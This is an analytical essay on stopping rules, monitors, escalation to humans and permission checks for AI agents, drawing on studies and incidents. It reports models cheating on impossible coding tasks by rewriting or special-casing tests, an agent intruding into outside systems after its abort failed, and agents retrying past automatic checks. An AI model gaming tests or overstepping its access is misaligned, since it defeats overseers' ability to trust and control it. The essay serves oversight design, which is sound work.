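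In his example from trade, a monitor can enforce the rule that a seller, once paid, does nothing except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver. A seller who stops after taking the money has broken no rule that the monitor can enforce. Similarly, when an agent is halfway through a transfer between two accounts, the harness can forbid it to start anything else but can't make it finish.

"Nobody waits more than N seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because the clock keeps running. Halting does work if the limit is in steps, since the step count stops when the program does.

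| Rule for an agent | Can a monitor that only halts enforce it? | Reason or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion before the harness has restored a backup | Yes | It blocks the first deletion that comes too early |
| No more than 200 turns | Yes | It ends the run before turn 201 |
| No new action after 04:30 | Yes | It blocks later requests |
| The work is finished by 04:30 | No | The clock runs on after the halt |
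| Every debit has a matching credit | No | A halt between the two breaks the rule, so use a transaction |
| The agent leaves a handover | No | The harness has to write one itself |
| Runs cost $3 on average | No | Later runs can bring the average down, so cap each run |

The last row adapts an example from the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, which list an average running time of three seconds among the rules a monitor cannot enforce.

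A checkable stopping rule must be a safety property, but that alone is not enough. The monitor must also be able to stop the program, see every relevant step and keep its own records where the program cannot change them. For an agent, this means that sub-agents' tool calls must also pass through the harness, and the agent must not be able to write to the turn counter or the harness's copy of the tests.

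Under this theory, a monitor that halts every run as soon as it starts breaks no safety property. The developer therefore can't tell whether a rule is good by counting violations alone, and has to count false stops as well.

Besides halting a run, a harness can restore a file or write a record. Later researchers have shown that monitors that can alter a run can enforce some rules about what must eventually happen. The rewritten rule therefore has the harness save the list of passing tests when the agent writes no handover.

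### Checking a claim that the work is done

Most agents also stop by declaring success, and an ordinary harness accepts that claim without checking it. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for agents that operate devices, prohibits this: "Stopping grants no completion authority." Its harness may accept a claim of completion only if evidence covers every goal, nothing remains unresolved, and no action still in progress could undo the result.

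Jason Liu's *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tests evidence-carrying termination, a method for checking such claims. Before the run, somebody writes a contract that lists the required answers and the allowed evidence and calculations. The harness records every tool result in a ledger. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that links each part of its answer to entries in the ledger.

Suppose the task is to find the region with the highest sales in March. The agent answers "North", cites four sales records and names the calculation, "take the largest". A program with no language model in it then checks that the records exist, that the tool calls succeeded, that the records cover March and the required regions, and that the contract allows the calculation. It also repeats the calculation and compares the result with the agent's answer. If any check fails, the program returns the reason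 and the agent has to continue.

Liu took 36 artificial tasks and made eight faulty versions of each, with faults such as a record for the wrong date or a reference to a record that does not exist. The stopping check from an existing agent program approved 252 of the 288 faulty cases, and the new verifier approved none. Both approved all 36 sound cases. A language model that read the full record approved 56 faulty cases and refused half of the sound ones. A check with access to the right answers approved 144 faulty cases, presumably because in those cases the answer was right but the evidence did not support it.

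The live runs are better evidence than the verifier's zero on planted faults, because Liu's contract was designed to exclude those faults. In 66 live runs that started from an unfinished state, the complete version of the existing program ended 40 with an unsupported answer, and the verifier ended none that way. Across these and another 66 runs that started with all the evidence in place, the verifier led to 97 supported answers and the existing program to 92.

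The verifier accepted an answer in all 66 runs that began with the evidence, so the totals imply that it accepted one in about 31 of the other 66. The remaining 35 or so apparently ended without an accepted answer, with each run limited to four decisions. Rejecting a certificate only sends the agent back to work, so the agent still needs a budget to end runs that can't succeed. The checks added only about 0.9 turns and a quarter of a cent per run.

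An accepted certificate shows that the answer follows from the ledger. If the sales database is wrong, the answer will be wrong too, and if the contract omits a requirement, an incomplete answer can pass.

*HESP* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that sort security alerts. Its software scores each possible cause of an alert and accepts the agent's conclusion only if that cause scores at least 0.8 and the agent cites at least one current observation that supports it. The software can also end the run once the evidence is sufficient. In one example, the model found the decisive observation at the third step. Without the automatic stop, it found the same observation but never reached a conclusion. After each run, a separate program replays the log and checks the counters, the budgets and whether every verdict by the software met the rule.

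### Contracts and the endings they leave out

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a fuller document for each run. The paper opens with the example of a system of four research agents, two of which asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The proposed contract has seven parts: the inputs, the required output, the tools the agent may use, the resource limits, the time limit, the success criteria and the conditions that end the run.

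Each success criterion has a weight, and the agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it has met reach a threshold. Suppose "all items processed" has a weight of 0.5, "accuracy above 95 per cent" has 0.3, "a person has reviewed the result" has 0.2, and the threshold is 0.8. A run that meets the first two criteria then fulfils the contract even if nobody has reviewed the result. A developer should make anything essential a separate condition, outside the weighted sum.

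A run under contract ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated (it used up a resource), expired (it ran out of time) or terminated (somebody cancelled it). This is clearly better than recording every early ending as an error. But there is no state for an agent that declares the task infeasible, or for an unrecoverable fault, although Ye and Tan list such faults among the conditions that end a run. The states also overlap. Ye and Tan describe a time overrun as a violation in their prose but as an expiry in their table of transitions. A run whose last permitted response also completes the task meets the conditions for both "fulfilled" and "violated", so the developer must decide which the harness checks first.

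Ye and Tan tried the contracts on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. Pairs under contract had a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, while the others had six rounds and no token limit. Average token use fell from 34,606 to 3,461, and the number of problems solved fell from 42 to 37, a difference that could be chance. Agents under contract could also see their remaining budget, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the limits from the effect of seeing the budget. In another experiment, a harness halted an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens only after it had used 56,000, the same kind of overshoot as in Khan's tests.

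*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that run computer networks and online services. It calls for stop rules that software can enforce mechanically and a record of why the agent stopped. Its contract ties each level of authority to permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks, budgets, ways to reverse a change, and an audit. The budget covers tool calls, tokens, time and risk.

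The harness can count the first three, but risk is an estimate. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that someone must calibrate such quantities for a stated set of tasks before the numbers mean anything. Until then, a risk budget does not meet the requirement that the harness can read the quantity.

The survey also sorts evidence by how far a harness should trust it. A signed record of a system's settings is authoritative. Written procedures are advisory because they go out of date. Chat messages and any log text that outsiders can influence are untrusted, and may suggest an explanation but must not trigger a change without an independent check. So a reading that reaches the harness without passing through the agent can still be a bad basis for a rule. The survey reports fairly strong evidence that such controls work for agents that only read and diagnose, but much thinner evidence for agents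 that change settings.

### What agent evaluations record

If a log merges "limit reached" with "failed", nobody can tell whether a larger budget would help. Most published tests of agents have this problem. Bouke audited 102 agent safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 to see what each one recorded.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it separate an exhausted budget from failure? | 10 | 10 | 79 | 3 |
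| Does it state whether the agent knew its budget? | 10 | 0 | 90 | 2 |
| Does it score safe stopping as an outcome of its own? | 26 | 11 | 64 | 1 |
| Does it separate a blocked attempt from one that took effect? | 11 | 12 | 79 | 0 |

"Other" covers evaluations without a budget and cases Bouke could not settle. Of the 64 evaluations that do not score safe stopping separately, 58 do not score it at all and six count it as failure.

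Suppose an evaluation reports that an agent succeeded on 40 per cent of its tasks. The other 60 per cent might be a mix of wrong answers, runs that the harness cut off, and tasks the agent rightly declined. Better training might reduce the wrong answers and a larger budget might let the interrupted runs finish, while the refusals may need no fix. Liu's study, like some other evaluations, does not separate running out of budget from failure, so readers can find the 35 unfinished runs only by subtraction.

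*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) is a study of coding agents. On tasks the agent could have solved, its main score is zero whether the agent hands the task to a person or the harness cuts the agent off at 80 steps. But the study also reports how soon agents declare completion or call a person after the evidence appears, so readers can partly tell these outcomes apart.

The evaluations also measure attempts in different units. Bouke found 17 definitions of an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of elapsed time. More than half of the evaluations (53) count only whole runs or tasks, or state no budget in the unit they use. Results in different units can't be combined to calculate a safe limit.

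The counts are approximate. Bouke recorded "no" where a publication didn't mention a distinction, so some of the 79 may have kept better records than they published. On distinctions of this kind, a second reader agreed with the first on about three quarters of a sample. Bouke rechecked 50 evaluations, but the other 52 rest on one reading. If every doubtful case went the other way, the number of evaluations that score safe stopping separately would rise from 26 to 38, or to 44 on the most generous count, which is still fewer than half. The questions also come from Bouke's own model, so they favour what that model requires.

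Bouke proposes a log with one row per attempt. Each row would give the attempt's number, the maximum number of attempts allowed, whether the agent knew that limit, the outcome, and whether any action outside the agent's permission took effect. It would also show whether the agent tried to stop and, separately, whether the harness carried out the stop.

### An abort command that did nothing

That last pair of fields comes from the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 whose abort command had no effect. In January 2026, the agent was attempting a security exercise that required finding a secret on a target machine. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. According to SecurityWeek, the agent gave the target a network address that clashed with another machine's. This disabled the target and made the exercise impossible.

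The agent broke into outside organisations' systems after its attempts to stop failed. In Bouke's terms, the agent was willing to stop but the chance of a safe stop was zero, because the harness ignored every request.

The broken command does not fully explain the attack, since an agent that can't end its run can still leave other people's computers alone. Anthropic has not yet examined this incident as closely as three related ones, so the connection between the failed abort and the intrusion is still unclear. Its first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed the run because it left out a set of transcripts with internet access. A field recording refused aborts would have made the run easy to find.

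A developer can test an abort before live use, much as designers survey a missed approach:

1. Replace the model with a short script that requests an abort on the first turn. Check that the run ends and that the log records a safe stop.
2. Repeat the test in the middle of a long command, with sub-agents running, and while the agent holds a database lock.
3. Break something first, for example by cutting the network connection or filling the disk so that the harness can't write its log. The abort should still work.
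4. Run all the tests again whenever the harness or its settings change.

The developer can also add a backup. "No tool call follows an abort request" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it. If a call does follow, a separate program should kill the run. That program has to run outside the harness because it is needed when the harness is faulty.

Anthropic now trains its models on some deliberately impossible tasks, in which it rewards them only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the training of Claude Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. Such training may make an agent readier to stop, but the Opus 4.6 version was already trying to stop and lacked a command that worked.

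### When the quantity is a poor stand-in for the danger

A rule can pass all six tests and still measure the wrong thing. Developers base stopping rules on turns and dollars because software can count them, but the danger may be a deleted file or a wrong diagnosis.

*Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026) contains an extreme case of a checkable stopping rule. The system first tries a programming task with little computation and, if the result fails a test, lets the model reason for longer. After 512 steps, the system stops if the first 64 characters of the model's reasoning begin with the heading "Thinking Process:". Otherwise, it continues to step 1,536. The check has a fixed point, a readable input and a clear result, but the heading has no obvious connection with whether more reasoning would help.

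On 48 test tasks, the rule got 35 right using 25,280 tokens, while a fixed budget of 3,072 steps got the same number right using 45,257. But the rule cut off one task that the longer budget solved, and in an earlier test on five other kinds of task it used about 5 per cent more tokens than a plain limit of 1,024 steps. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* calls the heading a model-specific proxy. A new version of the model might drop the heading, and the rule would then stop working without any error message.

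Better proxies can still miss errors. *Knowing When to Stop* treats passing the project's tests as a sign that the agent has checked its work, but warns that the tests may not expose the fault. The rewritten progress rule has the same weakness, since all 40 tests could pass while the program still had a serious error.

An agent can also work towards the proxy instead of the goal. According to Bouke, in the experiment where GPT-5 cheated on tasks whose tests contradicted their instructions, hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero. The agent in *HESP* likewise doesn't know the rule that decides whether its answer is good enough. A developer can show the agent how many turns it has left while still hiding the tests that measure its progress.

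The stability gate is also an imperfect proxy, but it is useful because it picks out the riskier approaches. A developer can judge an agent's proxy the same way, by counting the successful runs it would have stopped and the failing runs it would have missed. If the 15-turn limit stops two of 50 successful runs and ends 30 of 50 failing runs before the turn cap, it is probably useful. If it ends only three of the failing runs early, the turn cap alone would do nearly as well.

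Some dangers, such as Schneider's example of an information leak, have no usable number. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor that observes only one run can't determine that. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter, checkable rule, such as "send no message after reading a customer's file". That rule prevents the leak if the monitor detects every way of sending a message and every way of reading the file. It also blocks harmless messages, such as a note telling the customer that the order has shipped.

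## When should a stopping rule call a human, and what if no one answers?

A strict rule will sometimes block a harmless action, such as telling a customer that an order has shipped. Escalation means passing the decision to a person, who can often see at a glance that the action is harmless. It takes that person's time, and it achieves nothing if they approve without reading or are asleep.

### Three endings at a gate

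When a check fails, the harness can end the work in one of three ways:

- *Abort.* The harness ends the run or takes the smaller result, and needs nobody's permission. It did this in the address migration when the money ran short.
- *Pause for approval.* The harness holds the run and asks a person one question, such as whether the agent may spend another $2. If the answer is yes, the agent continues.
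- *Full handover.* The agent stops for good, and a person takes over the unfinished work.

A pause may take a person one minute, while a handover may take an hour because the new owner first has to find out what state the work is in. A pause therefore suits a decision that somebody can make from a few facts. If the agent lacks information or has contradictory instructions, a yes or no answer won't help, and a handover is better.

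### Where the threshold comes from

Developers commonly set the harness to call a person if the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the next action is irreversible, or if the cost would pass a spending limit. All three triggers come from weighing the burden of asking against the harm a mistake could do.

The simplest version comes from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?* Suppose the agent has a chance p of being right, a person's time costs a, and an error costs w. Acting then costs (1 − p) × w on average, so the agent should ask when

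p < 1 − a/w.

Suppose an agent issues refunds for a shop. Checking a refund takes a person ten minutes, worth $10, and a wrong refund costs $40, so the agent should act alone only if it is at least 75 per cent sure the refund is right (1 − 10/40). If it gets 10 per cent of such refunds wrong, the errors cost $4 per refund on average, which is less than the check, and it should go ahead. At 30 per cent the average rises to $12, so it should ask.

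For an irreversible action, the threshold can be so high that it is hard to tell whether the agent meets it. If a mistaken deletion costs $10,000, the agent should act alone only if it is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a developer would need about 3,000 trials without an error to be confident of that. Few developers have that evidence, so it is reasonable to send every such deletion to a person.

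The spending limit should also account for the person's time. It makes little sense to use $10 of someone's time to approve an extra $2. The developer could let the harness grant small extensions up to a fixed total and require a person's approval only beyond that.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats escalation as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent decides at each step whether to ask now or continue and learn more. The helper is a stronger model, but the formula also works for a person. It allows for a helper who is sometimes wrong, and for the cost of the steps that the agent would still have to take. If the helper is right with chance q, and the remaining steps cost r in total, the agent should ask when

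p < q − a/w + r/w.

If a helper is right 95 per cent of the time, asking costs $10 and an error costs $100, the agent should ask at the last step when it is less than 85 per cent confident. With 20 steps at $0.50 each remaining, that threshold rises to 95 per cent, because asking also saves the agent's remaining work. The agent should therefore ask more readily early in the run.

This formula compares asking now with never asking. An agent can also take a few more steps and ask later, when it knows more about how the work is going, so the best threshold is never higher than the formula's and may be lower. Shaikh proves that the best rule is still a threshold, but one that changes from step to step. The proof assumes that each step gives independent evidence about the outcome, though Shaikh acknowledges that real evidence is correlated.

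In a first test, letting a small coding model hand its work to a larger one partway through did better than checking finished answers at the same cost. The test used a constant threshold, so it provides little evidence about the changing one.

Both approaches depend on the estimate of p, which is often poor for agents. A constant bias shifts the threshold by the same amount, so if an agent overrates its chances by 15 points, a 75 per cent threshold works like a 60 per cent one. Shaikh gives an upper limit on the loss from such errors and concludes that a better estimate helps more than a cleverer rule.

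### Models have thresholds of their own

A developer who lets the model decide when to escalate gets whatever threshold the model has. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these thresholds in eight models by asking them to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

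GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53 per cent, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91 per cent. The fitted threshold for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B was above 100 per cent, so they would tend to escalate even at a stated accuracy of 100 per cent. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. A developer who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower the threshold by about 38 percentage points without changing the instructions.

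The researchers then told two models that an error carried four times the penalty of asking. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 62% | 65% |
| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples raised its score to 100 per cent, even on a kind of decision left out of the training. But the model only had to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and check whether the result exceeded 1, which a harness can do in a line of code. Without the stated accuracy, the model invented one and its score fell to about 84 per cent. The harness should therefore do the comparison, using an error rate from past runs where one exists.

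### A flag for impossible tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is the source of the earlier case in which GPT-5 cheated less once it could flag a task. The researchers changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description. In one version, they altered a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In the other, they kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected result, so no program could pass both without cheating.

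The agents were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were flawed, so any agent that passed must have cheated. Some rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or created a value that compared as equal to any text.

The main results come from 349 tasks based on real software faults. When the tests were contradictory, GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 on 49 per cent. An agent could submit its work up to ten times, and the harness listed the failed tests after each unsuccessful attempt. An agent that recognised the contradiction had no way to leave this loop.

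The researchers then let agents submit a fixed phrase that flagged the task for a person and immediately ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9 per cent and o3's to 12 per cent, while Opus 4.1's fell much less. The flag affected GPT-5's rate more than the wording of the instructions did, since looser instructions without the flag had raised it only from 54 to 66 per cent.

Bouke points out that the experiment never recorded the flag as a separate outcome, so these rates don't show what GPT-5 did instead of cheating on the other 45 tasks in every hundred. GPT-5 may have stopped more often or become less inclined to cheat, or it may have had fewer chances to cheat, since a flag ended the run. Across all the models, Zhong and colleagues found that allowing repeated submissions raised cheating from 33 to 38 per cent.

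The difference matters to a developer who has to assign people to read the flags. If GPT-5 flagged every task on which it would otherwise have cheated, they may have to read about 45 flags for every hundred impossible tasks. If it mostly failed more tasks honestly, there may be far fewer. A count of the flags would show how much of the drop in cheating they explain.

Nobody answered the flags in the experiment, so it tested an exit from the task but not help from a person. Agents might also flag tasks they could have solved, but Zhong and colleagues describe the loss on the original, solvable tasks as relatively small and recommend offering such an exit.

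### What people do with the requests

Users of Claude Code accepted 93 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may have preferred another plan, but they were at least considering the one they were shown.

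Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic describes in the same article. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

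Anthropic ran the same commands past its automatic check, a model that approves or blocks each action:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

The check alone caught 89.0 per cent, and counting the commands that only a person refused raises this to 89.6 per cent. Adding a person to every prompt would therefore have gained very little.

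Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have read less carefully than people whose own files a command could delete. Even so, the decline over a session supports the worry that frequent requests train people to approve without reading.

The catch rate also affects when asking is worthwhile. If the person stops only a share k of the errors, the condition becomes (1 − p) × k × w > a. If a click takes ten cents' worth of attention and an error costs $100, asking a reviewer who catches everything is worthwhile once the chance of an error passes 0.1 per cent. That threshold rises to about 0.7 per cent at a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, and to 2 per cent at a catch rate of 5 per cent. Each extra prompt can therefore make the others less useful by lowering the catch rate.

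Developers can require approval much less often if they limit it to irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8 per cent of almost a million sampled tool calls by customers' agents as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions would need about two approvals. A Claude model classified the calls without seeing what customers' systems did afterwards, so the true share may differ.

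OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a restricted environment and needs approval to act outside it. In one snapshot from OpenAI, 720 such actions would have interrupted the user, but a model reviewed them instead and approved 713. After the seven rejections, Codex found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The figures don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

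Users also reduce the number of approval requests. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn here is all the work between two messages from the user.) They had apparently moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which works only while somebody is watching. In OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a user can also approve a type of action for the whole session, and Codex then doesn't ask again before actions of that type.

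Agents start many of the conversations with humans. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude paused its own work, 35 per cent of the pauses were to offer a choice between approaches, 13 per cent to clarify a vague request, 12 per cent to ask for passwords or access, and 11 per cent to seek approval for an action. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

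### Pausing after repeated refusals

When Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without evading the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar limit in Codex.

The limit of 20 total blocks seems high enough to avoid most false stops. The check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions in Anthropic's tests, so a harmless run would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions on average. It could reach three blocks in a row much sooner if the check kept blocking the same harmless command.

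The limit gives less protection against an agent that keeps trying. The check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what the user wanted. If each attempt had that chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.83³). The 43 per cent figure is only an illustration, because most blocked agents presumably try something safer and repeated attempts aren't independent. Calling a person after the first block still makes sense for the most dangerous actions.

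### What to put in the request and the handover

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said earlier for consent. A user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. An approval request should therefore give the exact command, what it will affect and whether anyone can reverse it. Instead of "Run cleanup script?", for example, the request should read "Delete 4,812 customer records from the live database; the last backup is from 01:00", so that the reader has something specific to object to.

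A handover has to contain more, because the person must be able to continue or undo the work without reading the whole log. For the migration that stopped short of money, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Why the run ended | $15 left; the remaining stages and the reserve needed $16 |
| Present state | New table filled and receiving new addresses; shop still reads the old column; no locks held |
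| Not yet done | Full comparison of the two sets; the last two stages |
| Trouble so far | 37 addresses cut short; field widened and rows copied again |
| To finish | About $9, on another night |
| To undo | Rehearsed script, about $5; no addresses lost |
| Limits still in force | No server may stop writing to the old column after 04:30 |
| Decision needed | Finish or undo; no deadline |
| Evidence | Log entries and the comparison script's output |

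The harness should fill in everything it can read directly, and the agent can add what it tried and what it suspects, marked as its own account. The harness should copy the limits word for word, as it should when summarising a long history. The agent writes its share using the withheld part of the budget.

### What European law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, so an ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the rule. The person in charge must be able to:

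- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

The last item comes closest to a safe stop, and a button that shuts down the program halfway through a transfer would probably not satisfy it. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. Its strictest provision covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

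These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 14 sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't specify what the system should do when none comes.

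### When nobody replies

A pilot who lacks the required view at the decision height goes around first and tells the controller afterwards. The climb needs no permission, so an unanswered radio call can't delay it. When stopping is safe, an agent should likewise stop without waiting for permission and then tell a human.

Bouke notes that the models of escalation by Shaikh and by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju offer only two actions, continuing and asking. They leave out the option of taking a smaller result and finishing later. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of being right and an error costs $100, so that acting costs $20 on average. During the day, asking costs $10 and is the better choice. At two in the morning, nobody will answer until eight and the delay costs another $30, so asking costs $40. With only two options, the agent should now go ahead, simply because nobody is available.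 If it can instead take the smaller result and finish the next day at an extra cost of $15, it should do that.

Claude Code already aborts in one such case. When it runs non-interactively and can't ask a person, the harness ends the program once blocked actions reach the same limits, leaving any half-finished change in place.

An agent should continue if no one answers during a stage that must run to its end. Section 91.185 of the US aviation regulations sets a comparable rule for radio failure. A pilot in cloud who loses contact continues along the last route the controller assigned, at an altitude the rule determines, so controllers can predict where the aircraft will go and keep others clear. Similarly, once the script has changed the first server in the migration, it should change the other seven whether or not anyone replies.

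An agent can treat silence as consent when an action is easy to reverse, such as posting a draft on an internal page if nobody objects within two hours. It should never treat silence as consent to an irreversible action, because a reviewer who hasn't seen the request can't catch errors.

A pause also needs a deadline, and the harness can often calculate one. Suppose the harness had paused the migration at 02:05 to ask for more money. The last 100 batches would take about 15 minutes, the full comparison perhaps 20, and the trial of the new table 60. The first server must change by 04:30, so approval after 02:55 would be too late to finish that night. The harness could call one engineer, wait ten minutes, call a second, and take the smaller result at 02:55 if neither replies. If approval comes in time, the harness should repeat its checks before resuming, because conditions may have changed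 since it asked.

If 30 agents each ask one question an hour and each answer takes five minutes, they create 150 minutes of work every hour, enough for two and a half people. The questions may also arrive together when a shared service fails, as they did for Waymo's remote staff during the power cut. What an agent does by default when no one answers therefore has to be safe even if every agent does it at once. A developer can test this before live use by deliberately leaving a whole batch of requests unanswered and checking what state each run ends in.

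## Should the limits be fixed in advance or left to judgement?

The developer sets the default for unanswered requests before the run. They could fix every other limit in advance too, or leave each case to the agent or a person watching it. Flight rules do some of each. A weather reading taken on the ground determines whether an approach is banned, but the pilot judges the view at the decision height. A mix also seems best for most agent tasks, with room for judgement early on and a fixed limit just before any step that can't be undone.

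### The case for deciding early

A developer who sets a limit before the run has spent nothing yet and has no half-finished work to defend. The limit is also easy to audit, because anyone can later compare it with the reading in the log. A reviewer of a judgement call sees only the decision and an explanation from whoever made it.

Researchers have tested early limits on people who are losing money. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six ways of making people less committed to a failing course of action. Three worked best:

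- making a bad outcome less threatening to the person deciding
- telling people that others would evaluate how they made the decision
- having people write down minimum targets and change policy if the project missed them

*Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, reports that a detailed list of each option's pros and cons did not help. Part of the study is in doubt because the only repetition listed in *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of repeated studies, failed in 2021. That repetition concerned how people are held to account, so the result on minimum targets still rests on the original experiment.

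Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) ran experiments with senior executives for *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*. The executives strongly preferred to keep backing a new product that was failing. The researchers then tried five remedies:

| Remedy | Effect on commitment to the failing product |
|---|---|
| Pointing out uncertainty and possible bad outcomes | Small |
| Pointing out what else the money could do | Small |
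| Executives write their own stopping rule at launch | Small |
| Executives commit at launch to a rule that is already set | Large |
| A new person makes the decision to stop or continue | Large, by a slight margin the largest |

None of the five removed the bias completely. The third row conflicts with Simonson and Staw's result, because their participants also wrote their own targets. The conflict could have several causes, since the participants and procedures differed. Developers can avoid the question by setting the limit themselves. An agent that chooses its own budget at the start of a run is in much the same position as an executive who writes the rule for a favourite product.

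A limit can also backfire when results fall just short of it. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave business students the case of a company whose new car part had sold badly. Some students learned that the part needed a market share of at least 25 per cent. Its share was 25.25 per cent after one year and 23.75 per cent after two. Of the 62 students who knew about the minimum, 45 (73 per cent) chose to continue, compared with 31 of the 61 (51 per cent) who did not. Those who knew about it also rated the results as less bad.

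Liang's explanation is that the minimum became a goal in itself. A share of 23.75 per cent looks poor against the company's original hopes but close to the 25 per cent minimum. In a harsher version, the rule was to end the project if the share fell below 10 per cent, and it fell to 9.5. This time 60 per cent of the students with the rule continued, compared with 43 per cent of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

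The participants were students doing a paper exercise, and Liang tested only near misses. Still, the result resembles what happened in the flight simulators, where many Boeing 737 crews broke the new criteria by a knot or two and landed. Liang still recommends stopping rules but warns managers about near misses. With agents the remedy is simple, because a harness that enforces a $10 cap treats $10.05 and $15 the same.

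### What a fixed limit costs

Fixed limits also end work that should continue. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, showed that people sometimes make the opposite mistake to Boulding's executives by setting a mental budget for a type of expense and stopping when it runs out, even if the next payment would be worthwhile. In a laboratory study with real money, Heath's undergraduate participants sometimes quit although the future benefits exceeded the future costs, according to Fennema's (2008) summary.

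The closest equivalent in an agent is the harness's spending cap. Suppose a task is worth $20 and the cap is $10. The agent has spent $9.80 when it finds the fault, and a repair costing $1 has an 80 per cent chance of working. The repair is worth $16 on average, but the harness blocks it because the cap includes money already spent, whereas the value rule depends only on the next step.

A high total can still be a fair reason to stop, because repeated failures suggest that the task is impossible. It is no longer a fair reason when the agent has just found something that makes success more likely, as in this example.

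A model might also make Heath's mistake on its own when it can see its budget. A developer could test this by copying a recorded run and changing only the amount already spent. If the agent becomes more likely to quit as that amount rises, while the next step's cost and chance of success stay the same, it is reacting to the budget rather than the task.

Pala and colleagues also object that fixing the stopping condition beforehand discourages people from working out what is going wrong. They asked business students to decide how much of €1 million to put into a supermarket strategy, told them that it was doing badly, and asked again. Before the second decision, some students received a diagram showing how the main factors in the business affect each other. These students invested €433,000 on average the second time, compared with €624,000 for students who received no help. Students who received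 a plain list of the factors invested €489,000, which was not reliably different from either figure.

So understanding the cause can also help people withdraw. But the experiment had no group with a preset limit, so it can't show that diagnosis works better than a rule. Boulding and colleagues' executives hardly responded to better information, perhaps because they had more experience in explaining bad news away. The objection has some force for agents, because the limit of five useless searches in Zhang and colleagues' experiment cut off a tool that was about to recover, and an agent that had understood the fault might have waited.

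### Early checks that allow correction

A developer can avoid some false stops by using layered limits, in which early checks let the agent correct a problem and only the last gate requires it to stop. The proposal to move the last gate on a landing to 300 ft works this way, with earlier checks at 1,000 and 500 ft that lead to a correction.

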